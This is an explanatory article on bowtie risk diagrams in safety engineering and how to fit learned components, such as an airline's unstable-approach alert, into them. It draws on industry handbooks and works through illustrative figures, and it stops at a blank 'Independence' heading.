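# Bowtie risk analysis for systems with machine-learning components

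## What a bowtie shows and what a learned component changes

A bowtie is a risk diagram that links the possible causes of a loss of control to its possible consequences and shows the measures that stand between them. The loss of control is in the centre, with causes leading in from the left and consequences spreading out to the right, so the drawing looks like a bow tie. Safety engineers use it to check that every path from a cause to harm has a measure that works, and to show managers, regulators and front-line staff what those measures are. The method developed around major accidents in the oil, gas and chemical industries. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a handbook from two industry bodies, the American Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, also lists uses in shipping, aviation, rail, mining, nuclear power and healthcare.

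The measures on a typical bowtie are valves, alarms, procedures and trained people. Some engineers now want to add a learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour they fit to data by machine learning instead of writing it as rules. The diagram needs no new symbol for such a component, and most of the difficulty is in the numbers and assumptions behind the diagram.

### The elements

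Take a steel vessel that holds gas under pressure.

| Element | Meaning | In the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An activity, condition or thing with the potential to cause harm | Gas under high pressure |
| Threat | A possible direct cause of the top event | Corrosion thins the wall; a stuck regulator lets the pressure climb past the design limit |
| Top event | The moment of losing control over the hazard, before any harm | The wall splits and gas escapes |
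| Consequence | A harmful outcome that the top event can lead to | Flying metal injures an operator |
| Prevention barrier | A measure that stops a threat from causing the top event | A relief valve; regular measurement of the wall's thickness |
| Recovery barrier | A measure that stops the top event from causing harm | A blast wall in front of the control room |
| Escalation factor | A condition that makes a barrier fail or work less well | Deposits clog the relief valve |

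Choosing the top event takes care. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM) Bowtie* (2022), a guideline from a panel of the United Nations' civil aviation agency, warns against confusing it with an outcome and says that the field has no agreed definition of a good top event. "An explosion kills an operator" would be a bad choice for the vessel, because nothing is left to recover. The wall splitting is a better choice, because control has been lost but people may not have been hurt yet, so the measures on the right-hand side of the diagram can still prevent or limit harm.

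CCPS and the Energy Institute require each barrier to be effective, independent of the others and auditable. A prevention barrier must be able to stop its threat on its own, while a recovery barrier needs only to reduce the harm. Any barrier that has to act when a problem occurs must detect the problem, decide on a response and carry it out. A relief valve does all three with a spring. A warning light only detects the problem, so the barrier is the light together with the person who sees it and shuts off the supply.

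An escalation factor is drawn off to the side, attached to the barrier it weakens. A clogged relief valve, for example, is not a threat because it causes no harm until the pressure rises. An escalation factor usually has its own safeguard, such as a scheduled test of the valve.

A team must identify hazards before drawing a bowtie, because the bowtie itself does not find them. CCPS and the Energy Institute refer readers to other methods for this step, such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team uses a list of guidewords to ask how each part of a design could deviate from its intended state. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) uses HAZOP to identify deviations and their causes, then a bowtie to set out the barriers against them.

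### Two trees joined at the top event

Both halves of the diagram come from older techniques. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes through logic gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. An event tree starts from one event and works forward, splitting at each safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails, until every branch ends in an outcome. Pilkington explains in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* that the two trees share the top event, so an analyst can join them there.

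The join is a simplification, because a typical bowtie has no visible gates. Each threat has its own line to the centre, so the threats together act as one large OR, and each barrier on a line acts as an AND. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of combined modelling methods, explains the AND by stating that a failure passes a barrier only if the barrier also fails. The bowtie loses the finer structure of a fault tree. For example, a plain threat line has no gate to show that the vessel overheats only when two cooling pumps stop together.

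Whether this matters depends on the kind of bowtie. De Ruijter and Guldenmund (2016), in *The bowtie method*, reviewed the literature and found two main types. Qualitative bowties use simple cause-and-effect lines with barriers to explain a risk to an audience. Most quantitative ones keep the full fault tree and event tree and use them to calculate the risk. The review recommended keeping both types and having authors state which one they have drawn. Following this advice would prevent much confusion, since the two can look alike on the page. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) treats the bowtie as a qualitative model that analysts can quantify once they annotate it with risk estimates.

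Regulators mostly want qualitative bowties. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regards qualitative use as the main strength of the barrier approach because it can handle changing operations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* guidance recommends the technique when quantifying the risk is not warranted. It also notes that the diagram gives no framework for judging whether the chosen safeguards are enough.

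### Where the method came from

Nobody has settled who drew the first bowtie. The usual account, which Pilkington repeats, is that it was first mentioned in 1979, in hazard-analysis course notes from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) presented at the University of Queensland. Another account is that Derek Viner drew it that year in a lecture at a college in Ballarat, Australia. IChemE's history *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues* relies on the recollections of former ICI staff, one of whom remembers David Gill of ICI presenting the technique on an internal course in 1975. Gill's paper went into the 1979 edition of the course notes, which staff at the university received only in 2007. These are memories from decades earlier, but they explain how an internal British document became associated with the University of Queensland.

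The Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, on an oil platform in the North Sea, turned the bowtie from a teaching aid into an industry tool. The public inquiry concluded that operators understood far too little about their own hazards. Shell funded research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, and one former ICI engineer recalls showing the bowtie to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991, when it was new to them. Shell then made it a company standard, and other companies were following by the end of the 1990s.

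Aviation adopted bowties later. The CAA began with a set for what it called the "significant seven" aviation risks, which its specialists drew up with people from industry. According to *BowTie*, a UK government news story, five of the six senior commanders responsible for British military flying had also committed to using the method, and one command replaced its risk registers entirely with bowties in 2017.

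Bowties spread without a binding notation. The Ministry of Defence notes that no standards exist, and ICAO notes that there is no set taxonomy. Even the 2018 handbook belongs to a series that CCPS and the Energy Institute reserve for methods on which industry may not yet agree. The CAA uses "control" for measures on both sides of the diagram, while the Ministry of Defence calls them barriers on the left and controls on the right. The choice of top event can also differ. In the ministry's worked example, the top event is structural damage to a ship from a fire or explosion in its magazine. By the CAA's definition, that damage is a consequence, and the top event would be the fire. Putting out the fire before it damages the structure would therefore appear to the left of the top event in the ministry's diagram, but to the right under the CAA's definition. Anyone who compares two bowties, or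 copies numbers from one to another, has to check the definitions first.

### The basic sum

A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to act. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails to do so. With these two terms, the frequency of the top event is

$$f_{\text{top}} = \sum_i \left( f_i \times \prod_j p_{ij} \right)$$

where $f_i$ is the yearly frequency of threat $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of failure on demand of barrier $j$ on that threat's path. In words: take how often the threat occurs, multiply by the chance that every barrier in its way fails, and add up the results for all threats. Layer of protection analysis, a neighbouring method, uses the same ingredients; CCPS and Energy Institute describe it as working through one pair of cause and consequence at a time.

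This example uses invented figures for the vessel. The regulator sticks once in ten years (0.1 a year). The automatic shut-off then fails one time in ten and the relief valve one time in a hundred, so this path contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 top events a year. Corrosion becomes dangerous once in fifty years (0.02 a year), and its only barrier, the thickness inspection, misses it one time in twenty, so this path contributes 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The total is 0.0011 a year, or about one split vessel in 900 years. Corrosion is the rarer threat but accounts for about 91% of the risk because it has only one barrier. The right-hand side is calculated the same way. If the blast wall fails one time in ten, injuries follow at 0.00011 a year.

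The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. CCPS and the Energy Institute call barriers independent when no significant common mode of failure would degrade two or more of them on a path at the same time. Their example of a common mode is delayed maintenance, which can weaken many barriers at once. Suppose that when the shut-off is neglected, the relief valve usually is too, so the valve fails in one in five of the cases where the shut-off has failed. The regulator path then contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year, twenty times the earlier figure, although the diagram is unchanged.

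ICAO observes that teams often lack the data for a complete bowtie and rely on expert opinion instead, so different teams may reach different results. A bowtie's inputs can also change during operation. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for assessing the risk of autonomous systems while they operate, lets both the rate of threats and the success of barriers depend on current conditions. Analysts can often ignore this dependence for a relief valve, but it accounts for nearly all of the difficulty in assessing a learned component.

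### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Suppose the plant replaces its thickness inspections with acoustic sensors and a model trained on recordings of vessels with and without corrosion. The model outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, rather than a label such as "corroding" or "not corroding", and somebody picks the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. An alert that warns pilots of an unstable landing approach can work the same way.

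The model makes a missed detection when it scores a corroding vessel below the threshold, and a false alarm when it scores a sound vessel above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. In a test with invented figures, the model scores 100 recordings of corroding vessels and 10,000 of sound ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 5 of the corroding vessels and raises 800 false alarms. At 0.8, it misses 20 and raises 100 false alarms.

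Missed detections count as failures on demand in the basic calculation. Even if staff act on every alarm, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 with the same model increases the probability of failure on demand from 0.05 to 0.20, and the frequency of top events through the corrosion path from 0.001 to 0.004 a year. A learned barrier's probability of failure on demand therefore means little unless it is reported with the threshold.

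The sum leaves out false alarms because they occur when there is no demand, but they can still cause the barrier to fail. At the lower threshold, only 95 of the 895 alarms are real, and the proportion would be lower in a working plant, where corroding vessels are far rarer than in this test. Staff who go out to check eight undamaged vessels for every corroding one may stop responding to alarms. If they do, the barrier fails even though the model works exactly as it did in the test. An unnecessary response can also carry risks, and where the system acts on the model's output without a person in between, a wrong output can be a threat on the left of the diagram rather than a weakness in a barrier.

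Both error rates hold for recordings like those in the test. They may not hold under distribution shift, when the data a component receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. For example, a new compressor may add background noise, or the plant may buy vessels with thicker walls. An engineer can often list in advance the reasons a relief valve would fail outside its working range. A model given unfamiliar input still returns a score, which may not show any sign of uncertainty. Notes from a Hazards Forum AI workshop warn that algorithms with few training samples can be highly confident and very wrong.

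### Three ways a learned barrier changes

A bowtie is static, so it does not show how a learned barrier's performance changes. SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) comes from a European project on digital assistants in aviation, whose workshop judged bowties unsuitable for higher levels of automation. The paper lists several concerns, including that systems may evolve in ways that are hard to predict and that some give different outputs for inputs that appear identical. These descriptions do not separate kinds of change that call for different responses.

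The model's error rates can change when changes in its surroundings alter its inputs, even if the model itself stays the same. This can happen when the sensors age, or when the plant adds the compressor or switches to a more corrosive gas. The threat may also become more frequent, as it would with the new gas, so that two factors in the product worsen together. No one decides to change the error rates, and the change often has no specific date.

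When engineers retrain the model on newer recordings or adjust its threshold, the old probability of failure on demand describes a component that is no longer in service. An update that improves average performance can still make the model worse on one kind of vessel. Updates leave a record unless the system retrains itself during operation, in which case the model changes without anyone releasing a new version.

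People can change how they use the detector. Operators who are tired of false alarms may start waiting for a second alarm before they act. If the detector works well for a year, the plant may cut back its manual inspections, and the bowtie will still show a barrier that no longer exists.

Engineers can prevent updates by freezing both the weights (the numbers set by training) and the threshold. The component then raises an alarm for the same inputs as before, but its surroundings and users can still change. An unchanged model is therefore not evidence that the barrier still performs as described in the bowtie.

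## Drawing the bowtie step by step

As an example, an airline wants to warn its pilots of unstable landing approaches, in which the aircraft's speed, descent rate or position is outside the airline's limits for a safe landing. The airline installs a model, trained on recorded flights, that monitors the aircraft's data during the approach and raises an alert when it predicts that the approach will be unstable. The crew should then correct the approach or go around (break off the landing and climb away). If they do neither, the monitoring pilot, who watches the instruments while the other pilot flies, should call out the problem.

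The airline and its figures are imaginary. It flies 100,000 approaches a year, and 4,000 of them are heading for instability. The alert detects 90% of those 4,000 and gives false alarms on 5% of the other 96,000. Crews act on 80% of true alerts, and the callout fails half the time on average. Similar systems exist in research. SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* reviews machine-learning predictions of unstable approaches, and Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested such an assistant with airline pilots in a research simulator in Munich.

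### Scope and participants

The team should write down what the bowtie is for before drawing it. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) lists questions to settle first, including who will read the diagram, which rules and terms the team will follow, and who will deal with the actions that come out of the workshop. The audience determines how many bowties to draw. Front-line staff need a small representative set, while safety specialists working on a new design may want many more.

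A good scope for the airline is "approaches by the airline's jets to the runways it now serves, with the approved version of the alert at its approved threshold". The scope has to include the version and threshold because changing either gives the airline a different barrier. "AI in the cockpit" would be a bad scope because it covers dozens of systems without identifying a particular danger.

Manton and colleagues recommend a session leader, a scribe and experienced people from operations, maintenance, engineering and risk management. They warn that consultants who draw bowties alone tend to produce generic ones. *Creating a Simple Bowtie*, a guide from the software supplier BowTiePro, gives the example of a major IT outage, where operations staff and cyber security specialists will each identify threats and controls that the IT team would miss. The airline needs pilots who fly these approaches,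 the engineers who trained the model, the technicians who maintain the sensors and the analysts who review flight data. The engineers may know that the training data includes few approaches in strong tailwinds, while the pilots are more likely to know that some of their colleagues have stopped listening to the alert.

### Hazard, top event and consequences

A hazard entry describes an activity or material while it is still under control, with enough detail to show its scale and setting. Manton and colleagues would replace "LPG" (liquefied petroleum gas) with an entry that gives the quantity of gas and the type of tank, because they argue that generic hazards lead to generic bowties. For the airline, "landing" is too broad, and "unstable approach" is wrong because control is already being lost by then. A suitable entry is "Flying a passenger jet close to the ground on approach to a runway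 the airline serves".

The top event is that the aircraft continues below the decision height while unstable. The decision height is the height at which the crew must choose between landing and going around. This description identifies what has gone wrong and when, at a point where there is still time to prevent harm. "Runway overrun" would be a consequence, and "strong tailwind" would be a threat. "The alert fails" would be a barrier failure, which Boult and McCulloch (2017) rule out as a top event in *Introduction to the CCPS / Energy Institute Process Safety book*. If the alert fails during a stable approach, the aircraft still lands safely.

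The same event can be a top event in one bowtie and a threat or consequence in another. In *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside drew several linked diagrams for a NASA operation in which small drones flew beyond their pilots' sight. In one diagram, the top event is a crewed aircraft entering the drones' airspace, and one consequence is a loss of safe separation. In another, the same intrusion is a threat and the loss of separation is the top event. The barriers between the two events are the same in both diagrams. In the airline's bowtie, the top event occurs at the decision height, so both the alert and the callout are prevention barriers. If the airline had instead chosen "the approach becomes unstable" as the top event, a callout made after that point would be a recovery barrier.

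Denney and colleagues also found that diagrams drawn separately are hard to keep consistent, so they used one shared list of events and barriers and treated each bowtie as a view of it.

Consequences come next, before threats. Manton and colleagues advise this order because it helps the team gauge the size of the event and then define the threats better. Each consequence entry should give the worst credible outcome if no recovery barrier works. Boult and McCulloch suggest wording it as damage due to an event, so "injuries and aircraft damage from running off the end of the runway" is better than "accident". They advise against separate branches for injuries and deaths, since the same barriers usually apply to both. A hard landing should have its own branch, because a barrier beyond the end of the runway would not reduce the damage it causes.

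### Threats

A threat has to be specific, credible and able to cause the top event by itself if there are no barriers. "Bad weather" is too vague. Manton and colleagues give the example of a car journey, where rain, wind, fog and ice call for different barriers, so one entry for all of them doesn't help the team choose barriers. The airline can instead write "a tailwind stronger than forecast pushes the descent rate outside the limits" or "air traffic control clears the descent late, leaving the aircraft too high and too fast near the runway".

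A missing or broken barrier, such as the clogged relief valve, is not a threat. In Boult and McCulloch's example of an overflowing tank, the threat is excessive flow into it, not a level gauge overdue for maintenance. Likewise, "the alert misses an unstable approach" does not belong at the left-hand edge of the airline's diagram, because something else must have destabilised the approach first.

Another common mistake is to list "human error" as a threat. CCPS and the Energy Institute advise asking which barrier the error would defeat and attaching the error to that barrier instead. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, accept a very specific error, such as opening a valve too soon, as a threat, though they do not consider this ideal.

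### Testing the barriers

Under the 2018 handbook, a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable, but these tests can be hard to apply to a learned component.

Manton and colleagues judge a barrier's effectiveness by whether it is big enough, strong enough and fast enough. Speed matters most for the alert, because if it sounds two seconds before the decision height, the barrier may be useless even though the model's prediction is correct. A barrier that can stop a threat also may not do so every time. Boult and McCulloch grade barriers by how often they work, with the lowest grade for those that work less than 90% of the time. With the invented figures, the alert and the crew's response together work 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), so they get the lowest grade even though the model detects 90% of the approaches that need an alert.

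Independence is harder to show. In a chemical plant, CCPS and the Energy Institute would accept a control system and an alarm as two barriers only if the team could show they were independent, for example by using separate instruments. The airline's alert and callout may both depend on the same airspeed sensor, and both rely on the same pilot to fly the go-around. On a strict reading, they are one barrier. The airline could merge them, but the bowtie would then no longer show the callout separately, and the callout has its own weaknesses. The airline can reasonably keep them separate if it records what they share and does not multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

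A barrier is auditable if it has a performance standard and someone can check that it works. Before a tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, staff had taken its overfill switch out of service for maintenance and put it back incorrectly, so it could not shut off the flow when the fuel reached a high level. A simple test might have revealed the fault. To audit the alert, the airline can replay recorded approaches through the installed version and check how crews responded to real alerts. A good result covers only the kinds of approach in the recordings, so the performance standard has to name them.

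The last test is whether an active barrier can detect, decide and act. *Bow Ties in Risk Management: A Concept Book for Process Safety* (2018) sorts barriers into types by what carries out these steps.

| Barrier type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive hardware | It works by being there | A bed of crushable material beyond the end of the runway |
| Continuous hardware | It runs all the time | Ventilation in a chemical plant |
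| Active hardware | Hardware or software detects, decides and acts | A system that detects an unstable approach and flies the go-around itself |
| Active hardware and human | People and technology share the steps | The alert with the crew's response |
| Active human | People carry out all three steps, using equipment | The monitoring pilot's callout with the crew's response |

Manton and colleagues rank passive hardware as usually the strongest type of barrier, followed by active hardware, then a mix of hardware and people, then people alone. Both of the airline's prevention barriers are in the weaker half of that ranking.

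The model covers only part of the first step. It needs sensors to provide data, a threshold to turn its score into an alert, and a sound or light that the crew will notice. A pilot then has to decide to go around and fly the manoeuvre. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis*, a guide for Britain's National Health Service, includes a useful question from McLeod and Bowie: if every other barrier failed, could this one still prevent the top event? The model alone could not. Even if the airline connected it to the autopilot so that the crew didn't have to act, the barrier would be the whole chain from the sensors to the engines and control surfaces.

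Listing the parts of one barrier as separate barriers makes a system look safer than it is. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* gives the example of gas detection, an operator's assessment and an emergency shutdown, which together form one barrier. Listing "learned model", "cockpit alert" and "crew go-around" as three barriers would be the same mistake. CCPS and Energy Institute reproduce a drilling contractor's bowtie with 20 supposed prevention barriers and 32 on the consequence side. They expect one to five on each threat path once a team applies the tests. Training, procedures and model validation do not pass the tests, because none can stop an unstable approach. They belong further out on the diagram, as safeguards that keep the barriers working.

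### The bowtie for the unstable-approach alert

The main paths of the airline's bowtie now look like this.

| Place on the diagram | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Flying a passenger jet close to the ground on approach to a runway the airline serves |
| Threat 1 | Air traffic control clears the descent late, leaving the aircraft too high and too fast near the runway |
| Threat 2 | A tailwind stronger than forecast pushes the descent rate outside the limits |
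| Prevention barriers on both threat paths, in order | Alert with crew response; monitoring pilot's callout with crew response |
| Top event | The aircraft continues below the decision height while unstable |
| Recovery barrier on both consequence paths | Late go-around: the crew climb away before the aircraft touches down |
| Recovery barrier for consequence 1 only | A bed of crushable material beyond the runway slows the aircraft |
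| Consequence 1 | Injuries and aircraft damage from running off the end of the runway |
| Consequence 2 | Injuries and aircraft damage from a hard landing |

The diagram has two lines running into the centre and two running out. On each incoming line, the alert comes before the callout, because barriers appear in the order they should act. A real bowtie would have more threats, such as extending the flaps late, but each would need the same tests.

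Splitting the active barriers into their steps shows a weakness that the main diagram hides.

| Barrier | Detect | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert with crew response | The model's score crosses the threshold and the alert sounds | The flying pilot accepts that the approach needs correction or a go-around | The flying pilot corrects the approach or climbs away |
| Callout with crew response | The monitoring pilot sees a value outside the limits and calls it out | The flying pilot accepts the callout | The flying pilot corrects the approach or climbs away |
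| Late go-around | Either pilot sees that a safe landing is no longer likely | The flying pilot gives up the landing | The flying pilot climbs away |

The three barriers detect the problem in different ways, but they all depend on the same pilot to decide and act, so one determined to land could defeat all three. Only the bed beyond the runway works without the crew, and it helps with just one of the two consequences.

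This also affects whether the alert is worth adding. Manton and colleagues warn that when existing barriers have degraded, a new one is likely to degrade for the same reasons. An earlier alert could help a great deal if callouts fail because the monitoring pilot notices problems too late, but captains who ignore callouts may ignore the alert too.

### Writing escalation factors

An entry for an escalation factor has to explain how and why the barrier would fail or work less well. "The alert does not work" only repeats that the barrier has failed. A better entry starts by separating the ways the barrier can fail, as Manton and colleagues do for a tank alarm. They distinguish an alarm that has broken unnoticed, which is a failure to detect, from operators who respond wrongly, which is a failure to decide and act. Maintenance deals with the broken alarm, but the operators need an alarm they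 can see, a defined response, and the physical and mental fitness to carry it out.

The same split works for the airline's alert. A useful entry identifies what has changed, which step it weakens and what then goes wrong.

| Escalation factor | Step it weakens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The airline opens a route to a runway with a steeper approach than any in the training data, and the model misses excessive descent rates there | Detect | Engineers test the model on simulated and recorded approaches to the runway before the first flight; until then, crews see that the alert is unavailable |
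| Technicians fit a new type of airspeed sensor that smooths its readings, so the model receives sudden speed changes too late | Detect | The parts-approval procedure lists the model as a user of the signal and requires a replay test with the new sensor |
| A software update improves detection overall but misses more unstable approaches in strong tailwinds | Detect | Engineers compare old and new versions separately for each wind condition and hold back the update if any group gets worse |
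| Crews tired of false alarms wait for the callout before they act on the alert | Decide | Analysts track how quickly crews respond to true alerts, and the airline reviews the threshold when responses slow |

The last row is plausible. With the invented figures, crews would hear 4,800 false alerts and 3,600 true ones a year, so more than half would be false. A team of only machine-learning engineers could easily leave the row out, because the model itself has not changed.

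"AI error" is too vague to be useful because it could describe any of the first three rows, and several other problems. It is not a threat, because a wrong prediction cannot destabilise an aircraft when the model only gives advice. As an escalation factor, it does not distinguish between missed detections, false alarms and late alerts, even though missed detections and false alarms call for opposite changes to the threshold. Boult and McCulloch note that a non-specific factor leads to a non-specific control. The control for "AI error" would be something like "improve the model", which nobody can schedule, assign or check.

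CCPS and Energy Institute ask which barrier a human error would defeat, and the same question works for errors by a machine-learning component. Boult and McCulloch also ask what the actual error is and why it occurred. A team that starts with "AI error" might identify the alert as the barrier, missed detections in strong tailwinds as the error, and a lack of such approaches in the training data as the cause. An engineer can test that entry. More technical-sounding entries such as "distribution shift" and "model drift" need the same questions, since neither identifies what has shifted.

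A team could add many such factors, but CCPS and the Energy Institute advise using them sparingly. The Health Economics Unit recommends McLeod and Bowie's test, under which a factor belongs on the diagram if leaving it out would hide an area that needs regular action. A new runway passes because someone has to act each time the airline adds one. A remote possibility that calls for no regular action can go in the supporting notes.

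### Three places for a learned component

The model in the airline's bowtie is part of a barrier, but a learned component can also be the source of a threat. Suppose the airline connects a learned descent planner to the autopilot, and the planner keeps the aircraft high for too long on short arrival routes. This could make an approach unstable without any barrier failing first, so it belongs at the left-hand edge of the diagram as a threat. The entry should describe that behaviour, since "planner error" would be as vague as "AI error". Barriers must also be independent of the threat they are meant to stop. If engineers trained the planner and the alert on the same recordings, both models might have the same weaknesses, and the alert might not sound on the approaches that the planner makes unstable.

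The alert can also create a risk that belongs on another bowtie. A false alarm may lead the crew to go around from a good approach, which could bring the aircraft close to others that are taking off. On that bowtie, the top event would be a loss of safe separation, and the unnecessary go-around would be a threat.

The third option is to give the component its own bowtie. Manton and colleagues call this a multi-level bowtie in their paper on human factors. The failure of a barrier on the main diagram becomes the top event of a smaller one, and the barrier's escalation factors become the threats. The safeguards move onto the main lines of the smaller diagram but remain safeguards, because most would still fail the tests for a barrier. The rule against using a barrier failure as a top event therefore applies only to the main diagram. Two levels are usually enough, and Manton and colleagues see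 diminishing returns from adding more.

For the alert, the smaller bowtie could have the top event "an approach is heading for instability and no alert sounds in time". The main consequence is that everything then depends on the callout, which connects the two diagrams. This bowtie should cover only this one use of the model. Manton and colleagues describe generic bowties with "human error" in the centre as confusing on the right-hand side, because the relevant barriers depend on what people were doing at the time. A company-wide bowtie for "AI failure" would have the same problem.

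### Burton's causal model

A team that draws a component-level bowtie still has to work out what goes on its left-hand side. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) offers a way to do this by adapting an established model of dependability to trained models. In the established model, a fault puts a system into an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. The last column below applies the chain to an invented case.

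| Link in the chain | Meaning | In the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A limitation in the training data or the model's design, or a change in the inputs it receives | The training data contains few approaches in strong tailwinds |
| Insufficiency | A weakness in the trained model | The model has not learned how a tailwind affects the descent |
| Triggering condition | An input that exposes the weakness | An aircraft approaches in a strong tailwind |
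| Error | A wrong output from the model | The score stays below the threshold although the approach is becoming unstable |
| Failure | The rest of the system does not catch the error, and the result is unsafe | No alert sounds before the decision height |

An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years if nothing triggers it. The model might perform perfectly at every airport on the network until the prevailing wind changes at one of them. A later check may also catch an error before it becomes a failure. For example, a simple rule could sound the alert whenever the descent rate exceeds a fixed limit, regardless of the model's score.

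Burton arranges the possible countermeasures in a figure loosely based on the bowtie. Design-time measures act on the causes, for example by adding the missing kinds of flight to the training data. Operation-time measures are meant to stop the remaining errors from becoming failures. They include checks for unfamiliar inputs, plausibility checks and a second calculation from different sensors. Burton also includes exacerbating factors, which make a measure less effective and so resemble escalation factors. A shortage of recorded tailwind approaches would be an exacerbating factor, because it would make it harder to add those flights to the training data.

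The two kinds of measure are not interchangeable. In Burton's example of a model that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car, a plausibility check may filter out a pedestrian detected where none could be. A missed pedestrian is harder to catch because there is no output to check, and the miss may also be more dangerous. Burton concludes that where no effective operation-time measure exists, developers have to rely more on design-time measures. Consecutive errors are also harder to filter than scattered ones. If the airline's model misses an unstable approach for one second and detects it the next, the error does little harm, but a strong tailwind could make the model miss it for the whole approach.

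Burton also gives a precise form to the claim that such a system is safe:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

Here $I$ is the set of possible inputs and $M_S$ is the whole machine-learning system, including any checks on the model's output. For every input $i$ that meets the assumptions $A$, the system's output must meet the guarantees $G$. For the alert, the assumptions could include an approved sensor and a runway that engineers have tested. The guarantee could be a warning early enough for the crew to go around. Nobody can prove this for every possible input, so Burton replaces it with a requirement on probability:

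$$P\big(G(i, M_S(i)) \mid A(i)\big) \geq AC$$

When the assumptions hold, the probability that the system meets its guarantee must be at least an agreed level, $AC$. This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, which engineers never know exactly for a complex environment.

This formula helps sort the airline's escalation factors. An untested runway or an unapproved sensor violates the assumptions in $A$, so the guarantee no longer covers the flight. A software update replaces $M_S$, so the old evidence describes a different system. The formula doesn't cover crews who ignore the alert, because the system has met its guarantee once the warning sounds in time. This gap is a good reason to keep the main bowtie even when the component has its own.

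Burton developed the causal model for supervised learning, in which a machine-learning model learns from examples with known answers, and leaves faults in the computer that runs the learned model to existing standards. The pedestrian analysis illustrates the causal model but does not test whether teams that use it build safer systems. The causal model is useful for drawing a bowtie mainly because a team using it has to explain how a gap in the data could lead to a missing warning in the cockpit.

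### Validating the diagram

After the workshop, a smaller group has to check the bowtie against the actual system. Manton and colleagues recommend comparing the barriers with the maintenance system and the list of safety-critical equipment, and checking that written procedures cover every action expected of people. Barriers that rely on people also need a task analysis, which breaks the job into steps and looks for where it could go wrong. BowTiePro advises a follow-up session to validate the finished diagram.

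Each barrier needs an owner, whom Manton and colleagues define as a single role responsible for ensuring it works. The head of flight operations is a better owner for the alert than "the AI team", whose engineers have no authority over how pilots respond. A named engineer should be responsible for the model. The barrier's record should also include the model's version, its threshold and the kinds of approach in its test data, so that a reviewer can tell whether the diagram still describes the installed system.

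The airline can then take a few real unstable approaches from its records and trace each one through the diagram. If a flight became unstable for a reason that isn't in the diagram, the team has missed a threat. If the alert sounded and the crew landed anyway, the record should show which step failed, and the bowtie should have an escalation factor that explains it.

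## Checking whether the bowtie's assumptions hold

A bowtie can match the installed system exactly and still misrepresent the risk, because the method relies on assumptions about how failures happen. Six of these assumptions matter for a learned component, and a team can test each one with incident records, replays of past flights or a simulator.

| Assumption | Practical test |
|---|---|
| The team can name the top event in advance | List every output the component can produce and trace each wrong one to a top event. Then search incident reports and simulator runs for a loss of control that fits none of them. |
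| A barrier clearly works or clearly fails | Ask two reviewers to mark the same recorded demands as "worked" or "failed" under a written rule, and count the disagreements. |
| Barriers fail independently | List the sensors, software, data and people that each barrier needs, and look for overlaps. Then compare how often one barrier fails when the other has worked and when it has failed. |
| Causes run one way, without feedback | Ask whether a barrier's past behaviour changes the threats, the other barriers or its own future inputs. Compare records from before and after its introduction. |
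| Barrier performance is stable | Compare failure rates across months, places, conditions and software versions, using a limit set beforehand. |
| Engineers can find the reasons for a failure | Take a sample of known failures, change the suspected cause in each and run it again. Count how many failures disappear. |

### Naming the top event and judging the barrier

The airline's alert does well on the top-event test because it can only sound or stay silent. Silence on a bad approach can lead to the top event already on the diagram, and a false alarm can lead to loss of separation, which has its own bowtie. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, supports the general point that when a component's outputs are limited, analysts can be fairly confident they have listed the ways it can fail, even if they can't predict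 when it will. For a fully autonomous system that plans its own actions, Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the possible sequences, let alone pick out the safe ones.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, notes that bowtie analysis often makes existing knowledge explicit instead of producing new knowledge, so the search through incident reports is still necessary. A learned descent planner connected to the autopilot would be a harder case than the alert, because it could endanger the aircraft through a combination of speeds and turns that nobody at the workshop had thought of.

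The next assumption is that a barrier either works or fails on each demand, which follows from treating it as an AND gate. An alert that sounds two seconds before the aircraft reaches the decision height is hard to classify, and so is one that flickers as the score hovers around the threshold. Adelard warns that a learned component's sensitivity to noise can cause such oscillation. A written rule settles most of these cases. For example, the airline could count the alert as working if it sounds above a stated height and stays on until the approach is back within limits. Because those limits are numbers, two reviewers should seldom disagree.

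An alert is harder to judge when the crew slow down after it sounds and the approach stays within limits. Because the alert predicts that an approach will become unstable, the reviewers can't tell whether it prevented an unstable approach or was a false alarm. The airline can avoid this problem by testing the alert on flights recorded before it was installed, since those show what happened without it. These recordings don't show how crews respond to the alert, so the airline needs other data for that part of the barrier.

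### Independence

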